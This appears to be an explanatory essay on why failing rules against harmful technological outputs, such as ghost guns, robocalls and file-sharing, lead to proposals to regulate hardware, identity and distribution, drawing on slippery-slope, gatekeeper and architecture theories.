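# Why failed rules on what technology produces lead to proposals to control hardware, identity and distribution

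## What output rules and infrastructure controls are

Most laws about technology target a harm, such as unlicensed guns, forged documents or deceptive emails, and the police or a regulator pursue the people who make or send them. When many people break such a law and few are punished, lawmakers and engineers often propose a rule on the machine that makes the product, the identity of whoever uses the machine, or the channel that distributes the product. They have proposed such rules for encryption software, 3D printers, email and generative AI (systems that produce text, images or audio on request). Supporters usually argue that nobody can police the harm one offender at a time. Opponents reply that the new rule also applies to everyone who uses the technology lawfully, and that a determined offender will get round it anyway.

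An *output rule* forbids or penalises a harmful product or act. An *infrastructure control* regulates hardware, identity or distribution, which many outputs depend on, and applies regardless of what a given user does with them. *Escalation* is a move from an output rule to an infrastructure control, or from one infrastructure control to a broader one, to achieve the same goal.

Legal scholars have drawn nearly the same line under other names. Lawrence Lessig, in *The Law of the Horse* (1999), described law in its traditional sense as "an order backed by a threat directed at primary behavior" and treated it as only one of the tools a government has. Cheng (2006), in *Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior*, called that tool "fiat" and set "structure" against it. His example is a post office that collects letters in open wicker baskets, from which nosy neighbours keep stealing.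 A legislature could raise the penalty for mail theft and station a few officers beside the baskets. Or it could require steel boxes with hinged openings, which need almost no policing because few people know how to break into one or would bother. (Cheng's category is somewhat wider than infrastructure control. A steel mailbox protects letters and nothing else, whereas a rule on photocopiers touches everything anyone copies.)

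Structural controls appeal to regulators largely because they bind institutions. Firms are few, have known addresses and stand to lose money, while individuals are scattered and hard to track. A *control point* is a place in a supply chain or network where a few actors can allow or block what many people do. *Infrastructural power* (Ortiz Freuler, 2025) defines the internet's control points as the mechanisms and junctures that let whoever holds them restrict or shape the flow of information. Legal scholars call a firm at a control point a gatekeeper if it can prevent a wrong by withholding its product or service.

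### Levels of control

A rule can apply at several points between the harmful act and the machine. The table lists these points for an imaginary offence, forging paper bus tickets on office photocopiers.

| Level | A rule against forged bus tickets | Who has to obey it |
|---|---|---|
| Act or product | A fine for riding on a forged ticket | Forgers |
| Design file or software | A ban on sharing scans of the ticket | Anyone who holds a scan |
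| Distribution | Only licensed kiosks may sell tickets | Every seller |
| Identity | Every ticket carries the buyer's name | Every passenger |
| Hardware | Copiers must refuse to copy a ticket | Copier makers and, through them, every copier owner |

The table's order is only rough. Rules lower down tend to bind more people who have nothing to do with the offence, but requiring a name on every ticket could easily bother more of them than changing copiers would. Rules on design files are hard to classify. A scan of a bus ticket has one obvious use, so a ban on sharing scans is close to an output rule. An image editor has thousands of uses, so requiring its maker to block pictures of tickets works much like a rule on hardware. A fair way to classify a rule is to ask whether it binds people who would never commit the offence.

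American gun law now has rules at several of these levels. According to Syracuse Law Review's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, seventeen states regulate or prohibit 3D-printed firearms, and New York's new law also covers the instructions for printing one. The state rules are mostly output rules. New York's law also covers the printer, and calls for printers that compare each design with a digital library of gun parts and reject similar ones, according to ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026).

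In *The Layers Principle*, Solum and Chung (2004) divide the internet into six layers, from the content people exchange down to the copper wire, and argue that the best regulation attacks a problem at the layer where it arises. Suppose a country tries to stop online pornography by severing its physical link to the rest of the internet. Innocent users lose access to baseball scores and scholarly papers, while others can still reach the pornography by satellite or an international phone call. Solum and Chung derive the principle from the way engineers built the internet, which does not look inside the data it carries. Whether the principle holds for a photocopier, which could in principle recognise what it copies, depends on how well the recognition works.

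### A worked example: forged bus tickets

In this invented example, a city's 400,000 bus riders present 40 million paper tickets a year, at $2 each, and 20,000 of them forge ten tickets apiece on a photocopier. The 200,000 forgeries make up one in 200 tickets and cost the city $400,000.

The city's output rule is a fine, which inspectors enforce. Each inspector checks 100 tickets an hour for 1,600 hours a year, so five inspectors check 800,000 tickets, or 2% of the total. Even if they spot every forgery among those, they find 4,000 and miss 196,000. About four in five forgers go the whole year without being caught. Checking every ticket would take 250 inspectors, whose wages would far exceed the loss from forgery.

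In theory, a bigger fine could make up for infrequent inspection. A forger who considers only money stops when the fine exceeds *g* / (*p* × *c*), where *g* is the gain from one forged ticket, *p* is the chance that an inspector checks it and *c* is the share of fines the city collects. With a $2 gain and a 2% chance of a check, that threshold is $100 if the city collects every fine and $1,000 if it collects one in ten. Real offenders seem to follow this formula less closely. Cheng cites research in which deterrence falls much faster than the odds of punishment, and he doubts that heavier penalties can make up the difference.

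For the hardware rule, the city persuades the national government to require that new copiers detect a mark on the ticket and block copying. Three companies make all 500,000 copiers in use, so the regulator deals with three firms instead of 400,000 riders. Copiers last ten years, so after one year the rule covers a tenth of those in use. If forgers use copiers at random, that stops 20,000 forgeries, five times what the inspectors found. It stops fewer if forgers seek out old machines or switch to a scanner and a printer (such a switch is usually called *displacement*).

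Both rules burden lawful people. Inspectors check an honest rider twice a year on average, for about half a minute each time, and they check about 330,000 honest riders at least once. Once the old machines are gone, the copier rule applies to at least 480,000 copiers that nobody uses for forgery, and many of their owners never take a bus. The burden on these owners depends almost entirely on how often copiers refuse lawful pages by mistake. If each copier makes 10,000 copies a year, the country makes 5 billion, of which one in 25,000 is a forged ticket. If copiers wrongly refused one lawful page in 10,000, they would block 500,000 lawful pages a year, more than twice the number of forgeries. At one wrong refusal in a million, they would block 5,000, and hardly anyone would complain.

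This arithmetic is hard to avoid with a *general-purpose technology*, one whose lawful uses far outnumber the harmful use a rule is meant to stop. 3D printers, for example, make toys, prosthetic limbs and aeroplane parts, and ABC News reported an estimate of more than 3 million printers worldwide. American police recovered and submitted for tracing nearly 27,500 privately made guns in 2023. Even if each gun had come from a different printer, fewer than one printer in a hundred would have been involved. The comparison is crude because it sets a world total against guns recovered in one country, many of which nobody printed, and leaves out guns the police never found. Still, the lawful majority is so large that a small error rate in the blocking software could matter more than its success rate.

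### What it means for an output rule to fail

People who call a rule a failure can mean at least four things, and each one suggests a different remedy.

Sometimes nobody sees the violations. *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms*, from the US firearms agency, the ATF, concedes that it is difficult to know how many home-made guns exist, because they lack identifying marks and nobody has to keep records of them. The number of suspected home-made guns that the agency traced rose by 1,000% between 2016 and 2021, but that counts only guns that police recovered and sent in, and police forces differ in how often they do so. The California governor's office, as *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026) reports, said that the number of ghost guns recovered from crimes fell by 17% in 2025 and has fallen by 37% since 2021. Anyone who says that California's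 earlier rules on such guns failed therefore has to account for that fall. If the problem is that violations go unseen, the natural remedy is to make them visible, for example with serial numbers or better records.

A regulator may see a violation and still be unable to find or reach the violator. Zittrain's *Internet Points of Control* (2003) explains why rules on the source of illegal online content often fall short. The sources are often private individuals with no compliance department, it takes effort to tie a network address to a person, and some of them live where the court's judgment can't be enforced. Gun tracing has a similar limit. It follows a gun from its manufacturer through the dealers to a retail buyer, which let the ATF name the purchaser in 77% of the traces that police requested from 2017 to 2021, but a homemade gun has no such chain of sales to follow. The case for regulating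 a third party who can be found is strongest when rules fail in this way.

A rule can also fail because a court strikes it down, rather than because many people disobey it. The US Communications Decency Act made it a crime to send "indecent" material to minors online, and in 1997 the Supreme Court held the relevant provisions unconstitutional because they would also have restricted what adults could read. Courts can strike down infrastructure controls too. Zittrain discussed a Pennsylvania law that let the state's attorney general obtain orders forcing internet providers to block illegal pornography, and noted its constitutional weaknesses. A federal court later struck that law down, according to *Regulating Internet Content*, a legal news post on beSpacific.

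Finally, a rule can be valid and its violators known by name, yet nobody makes them pay. *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (FCC, 2025), from the US communications regulator, records 73,028 complaints in 2024 about sales calls to numbers on the national Do Not Call list alone. That year the agency issued one penalty under all its rules on automated and deceptive calls, $6 million against a man whose calls used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage voting in New Hampshire. Neither the agency nor the attorney general collected any fines in 2024. An earlier article, *Robocallers Fined $208 Million by FCC* (Harton, 2019), relayed a *Wall Street Journal* finding that the agency had collected $6,790 of that $208 million. The obvious remedy is more staff, money and lawyers. A government that will not provide them to enforce an output rule may not provide them for an infrastructure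 control either, though suing three copier makers would cost less.

### What resembles escalation

Raising the penalty for breaking an output rule is not escalation, because the rule still governs output. Cheng observed that legislatures "almost invariably" turn to the criminal law, and when that fails they tend to widen the offence or lengthen the sentence. For example, the US No Electronic Theft Act of 1997 allowed prosecutors to charge people who shared copyrighted works online without seeking profit. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, judged that without more money or priority for enforcement, the Act could not return copying to what it was before computer networks.

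A single statute can both strengthen an output rule and control infrastructure. The TRACED Act of 2019, an American law on robocalls, added a penalty for intentional violations and gave the FCC four years instead of one to act on them. Those changes strengthened enforcement without changing the rule itself. But the Act also enabled the FCC to require phone companies to adopt a system that authenticates caller-ID data (Brome, 2025, *FCC Steps Up Enforcement of Anti-Robocall Measures*). This requirement is an escalation because it binds every provider, honest or not, in order to reach the callers whom fines had not stopped.

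Some infrastructure controls have no failed rule behind them. Cheng's wicker baskets are hypothetical, and a post office that installs steel boxes on its first day is not escalating. Governments also build or seize infrastructure for reasons unrelated to output rules. Ortiz Freuler recounts how Brazil sped up an undersea cable to Europe to escape surveillance, after Edward Snowden revealed that American intelligence was intercepting traffic on the route through the United States. Calling a measure an escalation therefore requires naming the earlier rule, the goal it shares with the measure and the change of level.

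### Proposed, enacted and enforced

People debating technology often talk about a bill as though it were already in effect, but reaching that point can take a long time, as California's 3D printer law shows. It was still a proposal in June 2026. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the bill would have made it unlawful to sell a 3D printer that lacked firearm-blocking technology or was missing from a state list. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 26 September, and its sponsor, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said in *Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety Package, Drawing Praise From Legislators and Advocates* (2026) that it "stops these weapons at the source".

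The main requirement of California's 3D printer law is not yet in force. It cannot begin until ASTM, a standards body, has acted, and existing machines are exempt, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*. The state's Department of Justice then has two years to adopt performance standards, after which manufacturers get time to comply, according to *California Legislature Passes Groundbreaking Legislation to Stop 3D Printed Guns* by Moms Demand Action, which supports the law. New York's requirement starts in 2029 at the earliest, and later if the experts studying the technology find that it is not ready.

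The caller-ID rule is much further along. In August 2025 the FCC barred more than 1,200 voice providers from American phone networks for failing to comply with its robocall rules, after removing an initial 185 earlier that month. The FCC is therefore enforcing its rules, but only measuring illegal calls can show whether people received fewer of them.

### Histories, measurements and comparison

Testing whether failed output rules lead to infrastructure controls requires three kinds of evidence. The first is documented histories, because only dated sources can show that the output rule came earlier and that someone gave its weakness as the reason for the next step. The second is measurements of how the controls affected the harm and lawful users. The third is comparison across cases, which must include proposals that were rejected and controls that a government withdrew.

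The list includes cryptography, printed guns, spam and generative AI because somebody proposed an escalation in each. Cases chosen that way can show how escalation happens, but they cannot by themselves show what causes it, since the same weaknesses may be just as common among rules that never escalated. There is reason to think such rules are numerous. Cheng complained in 2006 that legislatures ignored structural laws even where these would clearly have worked better. Zittrain found the same year that American courts and legislators had made surprisingly little use of their power to make intermediaries help enforce the law or to redesign the internet. Lawmakers can also change the law to suit what people already do.

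## Theories of why a failing rule leads to a wider one

A widely broken rule leads to a wider one only if somebody proposes the new rule, enough legislators or voters back it, and it works through some machine, identity check or channel. Scholars have written about each of these steps, though mostly with milk, marijuana and nationalised industries in mind. Economists and students of voting have tried to explain why people support more control after a first attempt disappoints them. Lawyers who study intermediaries and the internet have tried to explain why the new control applies to a bank, a software maker or a cable. Many failing rules are never widened, so a useful theory has to imply something about when failure leads to escalation.

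### How a weak law wins votes for a strict one

The American law professor Eugene Volokh, in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), uses "slippery slope" for any case in which adopting one policy makes it materially more likely that other people will adopt a second, which some backers of the first would hate. Of the many routes he describes from the first policy to the second, the *enforcement-need mechanism* bears most directly on failing rules. When people ignore a law, some voters who never wanted it come to support stricter enforcement because they dislike the lawlessness more than the law.

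In *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes*, a post on his group blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh sets this out as a series of votes on marijuana. Voters can keep marijuana legal, ban it with light enforcement, or ban it with intrusive searches and stiff penalties. He sorts voters into six groups by how they rank these options and assumes any change needs at least 55% of the vote.

| Group | Share | Ranking, best to worst | Legal to weak ban | Weak to strict ban | Legal straight to strict ban | Strict ban back to legal |
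|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Legal, weak, strict | No | No | No | Yes |
| 2 | 20% | Legal, strict, weak | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | 20% | Weak, legal, strict | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | 10% | Weak, strict, legal | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 5 | 10% | Strict, legal, weak | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6 | 30% | Strict, weak, legal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Votes in favour | | | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |

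A proposal to go straight to a strict ban gets 50% of the vote and fails. A weak ban gets 60% and passes, and once it is in place, the strict ban also gets 60% and passes. A proposal to repeal the strict ban then gets only 50%, so the ban stays.

Group 2 would rather keep marijuana legal, but it thinks an ignored ban is worse than an enforced one. It therefore votes against the strict ban while marijuana is legal and for it once a weak ban exists. Group 4 switches from supporting the strict ban to opposing it once it has the weak ban it wanted, but group 2 is twice as large. Support for the strict ban therefore rises from 50% to 60%, although nobody's preferences have changed. If group 2 ranked the options as group 1 does, the strict ban would get 40% at the second step and fail. The group that tips the result can be as little as 2% of voters, as when the shares are 42, 2, 2, 0, 0 and 54.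 The direct jump then gets 54% and fails, while each of the two smaller steps gets 56%.

Group 3 fares worst, because its members like the weak ban best and the strict ban least, and voting for the weak ban leads to the strict one. If more than a quarter of them foresaw this and voted against the weak ban, it would fall short of 55% and nothing would change.

Preferences like group 2's are "multi-peaked", meaning that a person prefers either extreme to the middle. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June*, Volokh concedes that slopes are unlikely among fully rational voters who have unlimited time for politics and no such preferences. If a strict law is unpopular with those voters today, it will be just as unpopular after the weak one passes. The likelihood of a slope therefore depends heavily on how many people think like group 2, and Volokh offers reasons rather than survey data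 on that question.

His historical example is former president William Howard Taft, who opposed the national prohibition of alcohol because he thought nobody could enforce it, but was then willing to uphold warrantless wiretaps against bootleggers out of zeal for enforcing laws in general. Volokh thinks many people similarly resent those who break a law and get away with it, whatever they think of the law. After a ban, law-abiding dealers also quit and criminals take their place, so the typical dealer becomes someone voters are happy to see punished. Some voters follow a rule of thumb that more enforcement is better than less, or that one should persist with a goal once it is set. Politicians who persist tend to look strong, and neither they nor their voters like admitting that the first law was a mistake, so it is easier to say that it needs a little more enforcement. Finally, passing a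 law can change people's opinion of the conduct itself. The strict law then becomes their first choice, and the voting table is no longer needed to explain the result.

Volokh's strict ban is a harsher version of the same output rule, so his mechanism applies to escalation only if voters see a control on machines or identities as the way to enforce the existing law. The mechanism may also be weaker for such controls, because drug searches fall mostly on people the police suspect, whereas a rule on every copier falls on the voters in group 2 themselves. If so, those voters should support a control on 3D printers, which few voters own, more readily than a control on phones, which almost all voters carry.

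To confirm the mechanism in a real case, a historian would need to find people who opposed the original rule or were indifferent to it, and who later backed the wider one, giving widespread lawbreaking as their reason. If the wider rule's supporters had always wanted it and always had the votes, the first rule's failure didn't help them pass it. Prohibition is an awkward example for Volokh, because the United States repealed it in 1933. Voters in Colorado and Washington legalised marijuana in 2012, after decades of strict enforcement. Repeal fails in his table because the preferences are fixed and 55% is out of reach, but living under a strict law can change what people want. Volokh claims only that slippage can happen under plausible conditions. That claim is compatible with these reversals, which also makes it hard to refute.

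Another of Volokh's routes may fit the later stages of escalation better. He suggests that gun registration could lead to confiscation, partly because a government with a register knows which houses to visit. Tiresome paperwork could also put people off buying guns, which over the years would shrink the bloc of voters who resist confiscation. Both effects could occur even if everyone obeyed the registration rule. Similarly, a government that already has one infrastructure control may find the next one easier to add, and could do so even while the first is working well.

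### Price caps on milk

An older argument, based on economics rather than votes, comes from the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises. In *Middle-of-the-Road Policy Leads to Socialism Part 1* (1950), a lecture to the University Club of New York, he argued that a government cannot correct a market a little at a time and stop there. His example was a cap on the price of milk, and *How Price Control Leads to….. Socialism* (1966) reprints it.

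In a hypothetical example, milk sells at $1 a litre, and farms' costs run from 70 cents to $1 a litre. The government caps the price at 90 cents so that poor families can buy more milk. Farms with costs above 90 cents now lose money on every litre and stop producing, so families find less milk on sale, the opposite of what the government wanted. To bring those farms back, the government caps the price of cattle feed, which lowers their costs below 90 cents. The feed growers with the highest costs then lose money and stop growing feed, and the government has to consider a cap on whatever feed growers buy.

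The milk cap fails because people obey it, unlike Volokh's weak ban, which people ignore. Among technology controls, the closest parallel to the milk cap is displacement. Once ticket forgers have moved from copiers to scanners and printers, the city has the same reason to ask for a rule on those machines as it had for the rule on copiers. If Mises is right, controls should spread along the supply chain, each one responding to a gap that the last one opened. A control that was not extended for decades, even though people were plainly getting around it, would be evidence against his theory.

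Such controls are easy to find. New York City, for example, has capped many rents for generations without capping the price of bricks. In a passage collected in the Mises Institute's *The Mises Reader Unabridged*, Mises allows that the bad result might teach the authorities to give up price control altogether, and argues that further controls become necessary only if they do not learn this. But a theory of escalation has to explain why a government gives up or carries on. A government could also take options that Mises's two-way choice leaves out, such as subsidizing the high-cost farms or accepting less milk.

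### Slippery slopes as predictions and as events

The economists Rizzo and Whitman use Mises's milk as one of the opening examples in their more careful treatment, *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (2003). They separate a slippery slope *argument*, which is a prediction that accepting one policy will make people more likely to accept a worse one, from a slippery slope *event*, in which this happens. The argument needs an acceptable first step, an unacceptable later one, and a process by which taking the first makes the second more likely. The second step does not have to be inevitable or even very likely.

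Slippery slopes are hard to count because a convincing argument that one will happen can prevent it. If gun owners persuade a legislature that a register will lead to confiscation, the legislature may never create the register, and nobody will find out whether the owners were right. Predictions that never came true are therefore weak evidence against slippery slopes. The cases in which a government did escalate may be those in which nobody made the argument early or loudly enough.

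One process that Rizzo and Whitman describe works through incentives. If a state starts to pay for everyone's health care, people who eat badly cost taxpayers money. Voters who used to think diet a private matter may then back limits on fatty food, even though their values have not changed. Four beliefs link the first policy to the second: that the first policy had a certain effect, that the effect is bad, that a second policy would reduce it, and that reducing it would justify the second policy. Voters need only the last three, so they can support the second policy without realising that the first one caused the problem.

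This gives a fairly clear test for infrastructure controls. If voters or officials stop believing that the wider rule would work, the failed rule should no longer lead to it. New York's printer requirement makes this third belief a formal condition, because it cannot start until experts find the technology ready. If governments continue with a control after experts tell them it will not work, they must have some other motive, perhaps one on Volokh's list.

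Rizzo and Whitman also show how two majorities can produce a result that almost nobody wants. In their example, 49% of voters want generous welfare but would rather keep the existing system than have generous welfare with tight immigration limits. Another 49% prefer the existing system, but want the limits if welfare becomes generous. The last 2% want both. Generous welfare wins with 51% (the first group and the last), and then the limits win with 51% (the second group and the last), although 98% of voters would rather have kept the existing system. Those 98% could vote to go back, but Rizzo and Whitman observe that reversing a policy can cost so much that nobody does it. An infrastructure control may be an extreme case, because manufacturers would not recover the money they spent redesigning their machines if the rule were repealed.

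They also take up three objections that a believer in rational choice might raise. One, the "automaton" objection, is that future lawmakers can simply refuse to take the bad step. Volokh gives the better answer, that future lawmakers are often different people with different preferences. Another, the "imputation" objection, is that if the bad outcome is foreseeable, the first step should already look bad. But foreseeing it can take a lot of work, and a voter whose single vote changes nothing has little reason to do it.

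The "presentism" objection is harder to dismiss. People take the last step only if it looks good to them by then, and they may be right. A city that tries fines for ten years, finds that they don't work, and then requires copiers to block ticket images may have learned something, much as Cheng's post office would have by replacing its wicker baskets with steel boxes. Anyone who calls this a slippery slope has to show that the later judgment was worse than the earlier one, not just different. Rizzo and Whitman's scheme cannot establish that by itself. It also includes so many processes that nearly any sequence of two laws fits one of them after the fact, so an account of a real case has to name the process and show that people acted on it.

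### Moving up a scale of coercion

Political scientists have approached the same problem by asking which tools governments use first. The best-known hypothesis came from the Canadian scholar Bruce Doern and his colleagues, beginning with a 1974 volume he edited with V. Seymour Wilson. As Howlett and Ramesh (1993) explain in *Patterns of Policy Instrument Choice*, Doern arranged the tools of government by how much state coercion they involve. The scale first ran from self-regulation through exhortation and subsidies to regulation, and taxation and public ownership were added later. Doern assumed that any tool could technically achieve any goal, so a liberal democracy would begin with the least coercive one and "move up the scale" only when the people it was trying to influence resisted, or when the public kept demanding change.

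This looks like a theory of escalation. It implies that governments will try voluntary pledges before legal duties, and milder duties before harsher ones. A government that began with its harshest tool would be evidence against the theory.

Howlett and Ramesh report that governments often begin with a coercive tool to look tough. Resistance does not always explain what follows, because in social policy the public often demands more regulation and spending than the government wants to provide. They also doubt that anyone can measure coercion well enough to build the scale, and ask, for example, whether a tax is more coercive than a state-owned company. They think Doern's scale seems to rank tools by how precisely they target people rather than by coercion. In *Policy Instruments and the Study of Public Policy*, Woodside (1986) also questioned whether coercion is the main difference between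 tools. He argued that ideology, crises and budgets limit which tools a government can realistically use, and noted that governments punish social security abuse much more severely than tax evasion, partly because the public minds tax evasion less.

The problem of measuring coercion is serious for infrastructure controls. Prison is far more coercive for each ticket forger than a chip that stops copiers reproducing tickets is for each copier owner, but the chip affects every copier owner in the country. Moving from prison to the chip might therefore count as a step down on Doern's scale. If the scale actually ranks precision, escalation usually means moving to less precise tools, which is a different claim from Doern's.

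Privatisation is the largest piece of evidence against the hypothesis. From the early 1980s, most governments tried to sell state-owned companies or hand public services to private firms, and so moved down the scale together. Doern's followers can explain a sale by either a government's stronger belief in markets or weaker public pressure for state ownership. Howlett and Ramesh object that an account allowing for both gives no way to tell which one mattered.

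Howlett and Ramesh also discuss a rival account by the British political scientist Christopher Hood, who thought that governments choose among four resources: information, legal authority, money and organisation. He thought governments prefer to use bureaucracy sparingly and turn to coercion mainly when they want to target particular groups closely. He also suggested that technological change can make an old tool ineffective, and that policymakers then pick a new one by analogy with an earlier situation. That seems a fair description of how people argue about new machines, though Howlett and Ramesh complain that Hood, too, was vague about how these forces combine.

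In a related study, *Governance and Coercion*, Sager (2009) compared the alcohol control policies of Switzerland's cantons (its member states). He used regression analysis to separate the influence of several factors, and found that cantons with strong public-private networks had adopted more restrictive policies, of a kind that only a public authority can enforce. Many writers on "governance", meaning rule through networks of public and private bodies instead of by government alone, had assumed that sharing power with private groups would lead to softer policies, because coercion belongs to the state. Sager tested this assumption against an opposing hypothesis from the literature on policy tools. He concluded that the people in these networks choose tools for their expected results rather than for how well they suit a cooperative style of working.

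Doern's sequence rests partly on the assumption that the people with a say in a policy lean towards the mildest tool, and this result undermines that assumption. But comparing cantons cannot show whether any canton moved from a soft rule to a strict one after the soft one failed. The regression also had few cases, because Switzerland has only 26 cantons.

### Why the new rule falls on a gatekeeper

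These theories explain little about what the wider rule will control. A government that wants to stop forged tickets could control paper, ink, copiers or ticket kiosks. The standard legal answer begins with *Gatekeepers*, in which Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for wrongs that they could have prevented but neither committed nor mainly profited from. His examples included the liability of accountants and lawyers for their clients' frauds, and he called such liability a way of turning a wrongdoer's business contacts into "cops on the beat".

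Kraakman's test, which Zittrain quotes in full, has four conditions. The misconduct must be serious, and workable penalties must be unable to deter it. Gatekeepers must lack sufficient reasons of their own to prevent it. They must be able and willing to stop it reliably, whatever wrongdoers want and whatever market alternatives they have. Legal rules must be able to get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost. Kraakman also counted harm to innocent people, such as when a duty to check up on clients damages a firm's relations with honest ones.

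Under Kraakman's test, the city should not hold copier makers responsible for forged bus tickets. The first condition is only partly met, because fines do not deter the forgers but the city's loss is hardly serious by national standards. The second is met, because copier makers lose nothing when a customer copies a ticket and so have no reason of their own to act. The third is far from met, because forgers can easily switch machines. The fourth depends on how often copiers would block lawful copies by mistake.

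Kraakman wrote about when gatekeeper liability is a good idea, so a legislature that ignores his conditions does not prove him wrong. If his test is used as a prediction, it implies that wider rules will fall on firms that wrongdoers cannot avoid and that can recognise the wrong cheaply. Rules aimed at a supplier with many easy substitutes would be evidence against that prediction. A legislature may instead choose a firm mainly because it is large, known and within reach of the courts, even though those qualities do not make it good at spotting misconduct.

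Kraakman distinguished three kinds of gatekeeper. A whistleblower reports misconduct, a bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, and a chaperone works closely enough with clients to watch and influence them. A provider that checks a customer's identity acts as a bouncer. Having a printer inspect each design for gun parts requires the kind of judgment a chaperone makes, but without the chaperone's knowledge of the client. This may be why rules that require such inspection tend to have problems with errors.

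Zittrain's early internet cases show another difficulty. In 1991 a court treated CompuServe, an online service, as something like a bookseller and excused it from liability for a newsletter it had not screened. In 1995 another court held that a rival, Prodigy, was more like a newspaper publisher because it did screen its message boards. Companies therefore had a reason to stop screening, and the Prodigy court acknowledged that the company might prefer to become more passive. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision by statute in 1996, so in that instance lawmakers removed a burden from the gatekeeper.

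An economic model by Hua and Spier (2023) adds a condition that Kraakman's list only implies, which is that platform liability helps when harmful firms cannot pay for the damage they do. In the model, a platform connects users with both safe and harmful firms. If the harmful firms can pay, the law can make them do so, and platform liability is unwarranted. But suppose a seller gains $30 from a sale that does $100 of harm, and has only $10 to its name. A court can take the $10, and the seller still comes out $20 ahead. If the platform has to cover some of the remaining $90, it has a reason to charge more for access, which drives out such sellers, and to spend money on finding and removing them. Hua and Spier warn that full liability can lead a platform to spend too much on this, so the best rule may make it pay only part. If their reasoning describes real legislatures, gatekeeper rules should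 cluster where offenders are poor, anonymous or abroad, a description that fits spam and home-made guns better than corporate fraud.

### Changing the architecture

While Kraakman's gatekeepers are people and firms, Lawrence Lessig's theory is about design. He argued that law, social norms, markets and architecture all constrain behaviour, and that computer code is the architecture of the internet. In Harvard Magazine's *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, he explained that the early internet was hard to police because its basic protocols moved data without recording what it contained or who in real life had sent it. A government that can identify neither the sender nor the content has little chance of enforcing rules about either.

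But people wrote those protocols and can change them, so Lessig thought it a mistake to treat the difficulty as fixed. His theory implies that governments which cannot enforce a rule online will push for designs that identify users or reveal content. Such an infrastructure control can make the output rule enforceable again without replacing it, as authenticated caller ID is meant to do by showing who placed a call. Zittrain distinguishes this strategy, which alters the technology so that the state can find the wrongdoer itself, from Kraakman's, which enlists an intermediary to stop the wrongdoer.

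Lessig identified a limit on his own theory in *The Limits in Open Code* (1999). He argued that the spread of open-source software would reduce governments' power to regulate the internet, because anyone can remove a feature that a government has put in. Zittrain doubted that this protects much, because a regulator can read open code as easily as anyone else, and makers of operating systems and security software can remotely disable both open and closed programs on the computers they update. He thought the decisive question would be when the law may order those companies to do so. The theory therefore makes opposite forecasts depending on whether a company still controls the machines that run the software.

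*Regulation by Software* (2005) argues that Lessig was wrong to equate software with physical architecture. Software applies rigid rules, may hide how it works, is impossible to ignore, and can fail suddenly. Sudden failure matters a good deal for infrastructure controls, because a trick for fooling a copier's software can reach every forger in the country the same day, whereas a steel mailbox still stops most thieves after one learns to open it. In *Demystifying Lessig*, Mayer-Schonberger (2008) argues more broadly that Lessig pictures society's problems as a set of individual market choices and overrates transparency as a cure. That is a reason to look at how a design rule came about, including who bargained over it, as well as what it makes possible.

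### Governing through infrastructure that already exists

Internet scholars have since described a general "turn to infrastructure". DeNardis and Musiani (2016), in *Governance by Infrastructure*, note that domain names, addresses and protocols have always been instruments of power, used mostly to keep the internet stable. They argue that governments and companies increasingly use these systems for political and economic purposes that their designers did not intend, including surveillance, censorship and law enforcement by private firms. For example, a court can punish a website's operator by ordering a registry to delete the site's domain name.

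This adds a reason to expect that governments will use control points that already exist. Building a new one takes money and time, while using an existing one may take a single order. It also suggests that once a control point is set up for one purpose, people will ask to use it for others, which resembles Volokh's point that a gun register makes confiscation easier. A control point that governments had used for decades only for its original purpose would be evidence against this. The case for governing AI through its chips, which rests on four properties of the chips and their supply chain, is also a claim about where control is easy.

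Ortiz Freuler sorts what governments do into six strategies. Governments can pay for new connections that bypass a control point, put a neutral layer around it, break up the companies that hold it, share out its governance, seize it, or create smaller local versions. His example of a bypass is Brazil's cable to Europe, and his example of a neutral layer is India's Open Network for Digital Commerce, a set of shared protocols that reduces the power of the few companies dominating online shopping. Several of these strategies weaken someone else's control, so they are not infrastructure controls.

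Ortiz Freuler's explanation for the trend also competes with the others. He attributes it mainly to governments' wish for sovereignty and to the shortcomings of a system in which states, companies and civil groups were supposed to run the internet together. Failed output rules play a small part in his account. The nearest thing to escalation he describes is the requirement that companies keep data inside a country, which lets its government threaten to seize the servers of a firm that ignores local law. American officials criticised such rules when India proposed them, then in 2020 began urging other governments to shut Chinese companies out of their networks. If rivalry between states drives most infrastructure controls, they should appear about as often where no output rule had failed as where one had. The six strategies cannot settle that, because Ortiz Freuler chose his examples for prominence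 and variety, and a typology does not show how often each type occurs.

### Failed rules that go another way

The objection to all these theories is that people can respond to a failing rule by dropping it, tolerating breaches or policing it better. Zittrain compares dropping a rule to a university laying flagstones where students already walk instead of fencing off the grass. He thinks this is most likely for conduct that is wrong mainly because the law forbids it, such as parking offences. When the wrong is serious or lawmakers are determined, pointing out that a rule is hard to enforce tends to make them more inventive.

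Copying music seemed to fall in between. Two American scholars, William Fisher and Neil Netanel, proposed legalizing file-sharing and taxing things like internet service or computers to pay musicians according to how often people downloaded their work. Zittrain liked the idea but did not expect publishers to accept it. He expected them to keep suing people who shared files while selling music cheaply through services such as iTunes, in the hope that many listeners would pay a small fee rather than search for a pirate copy. That approach reduces the motive for breaking the rule and needs no new control on computers or networks.

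The US Supreme Court also held back when it ruled in 2005 against Grokster, a company whose software let people swap files directly with one another. The court based its ruling on how Grokster had promoted the software, and said that failing to filter out pirated files could not by itself make a company liable. Grokster shut down, but its software kept working on users' computers because it did not depend on a central service. Zittrain predicted that the loss of such control points would push publishers towards software authors, whom they might ask to build in a way to alter or recall programs after release. In that case, the failure of a gatekeeper rule would lead to a new control one step closer to the user.

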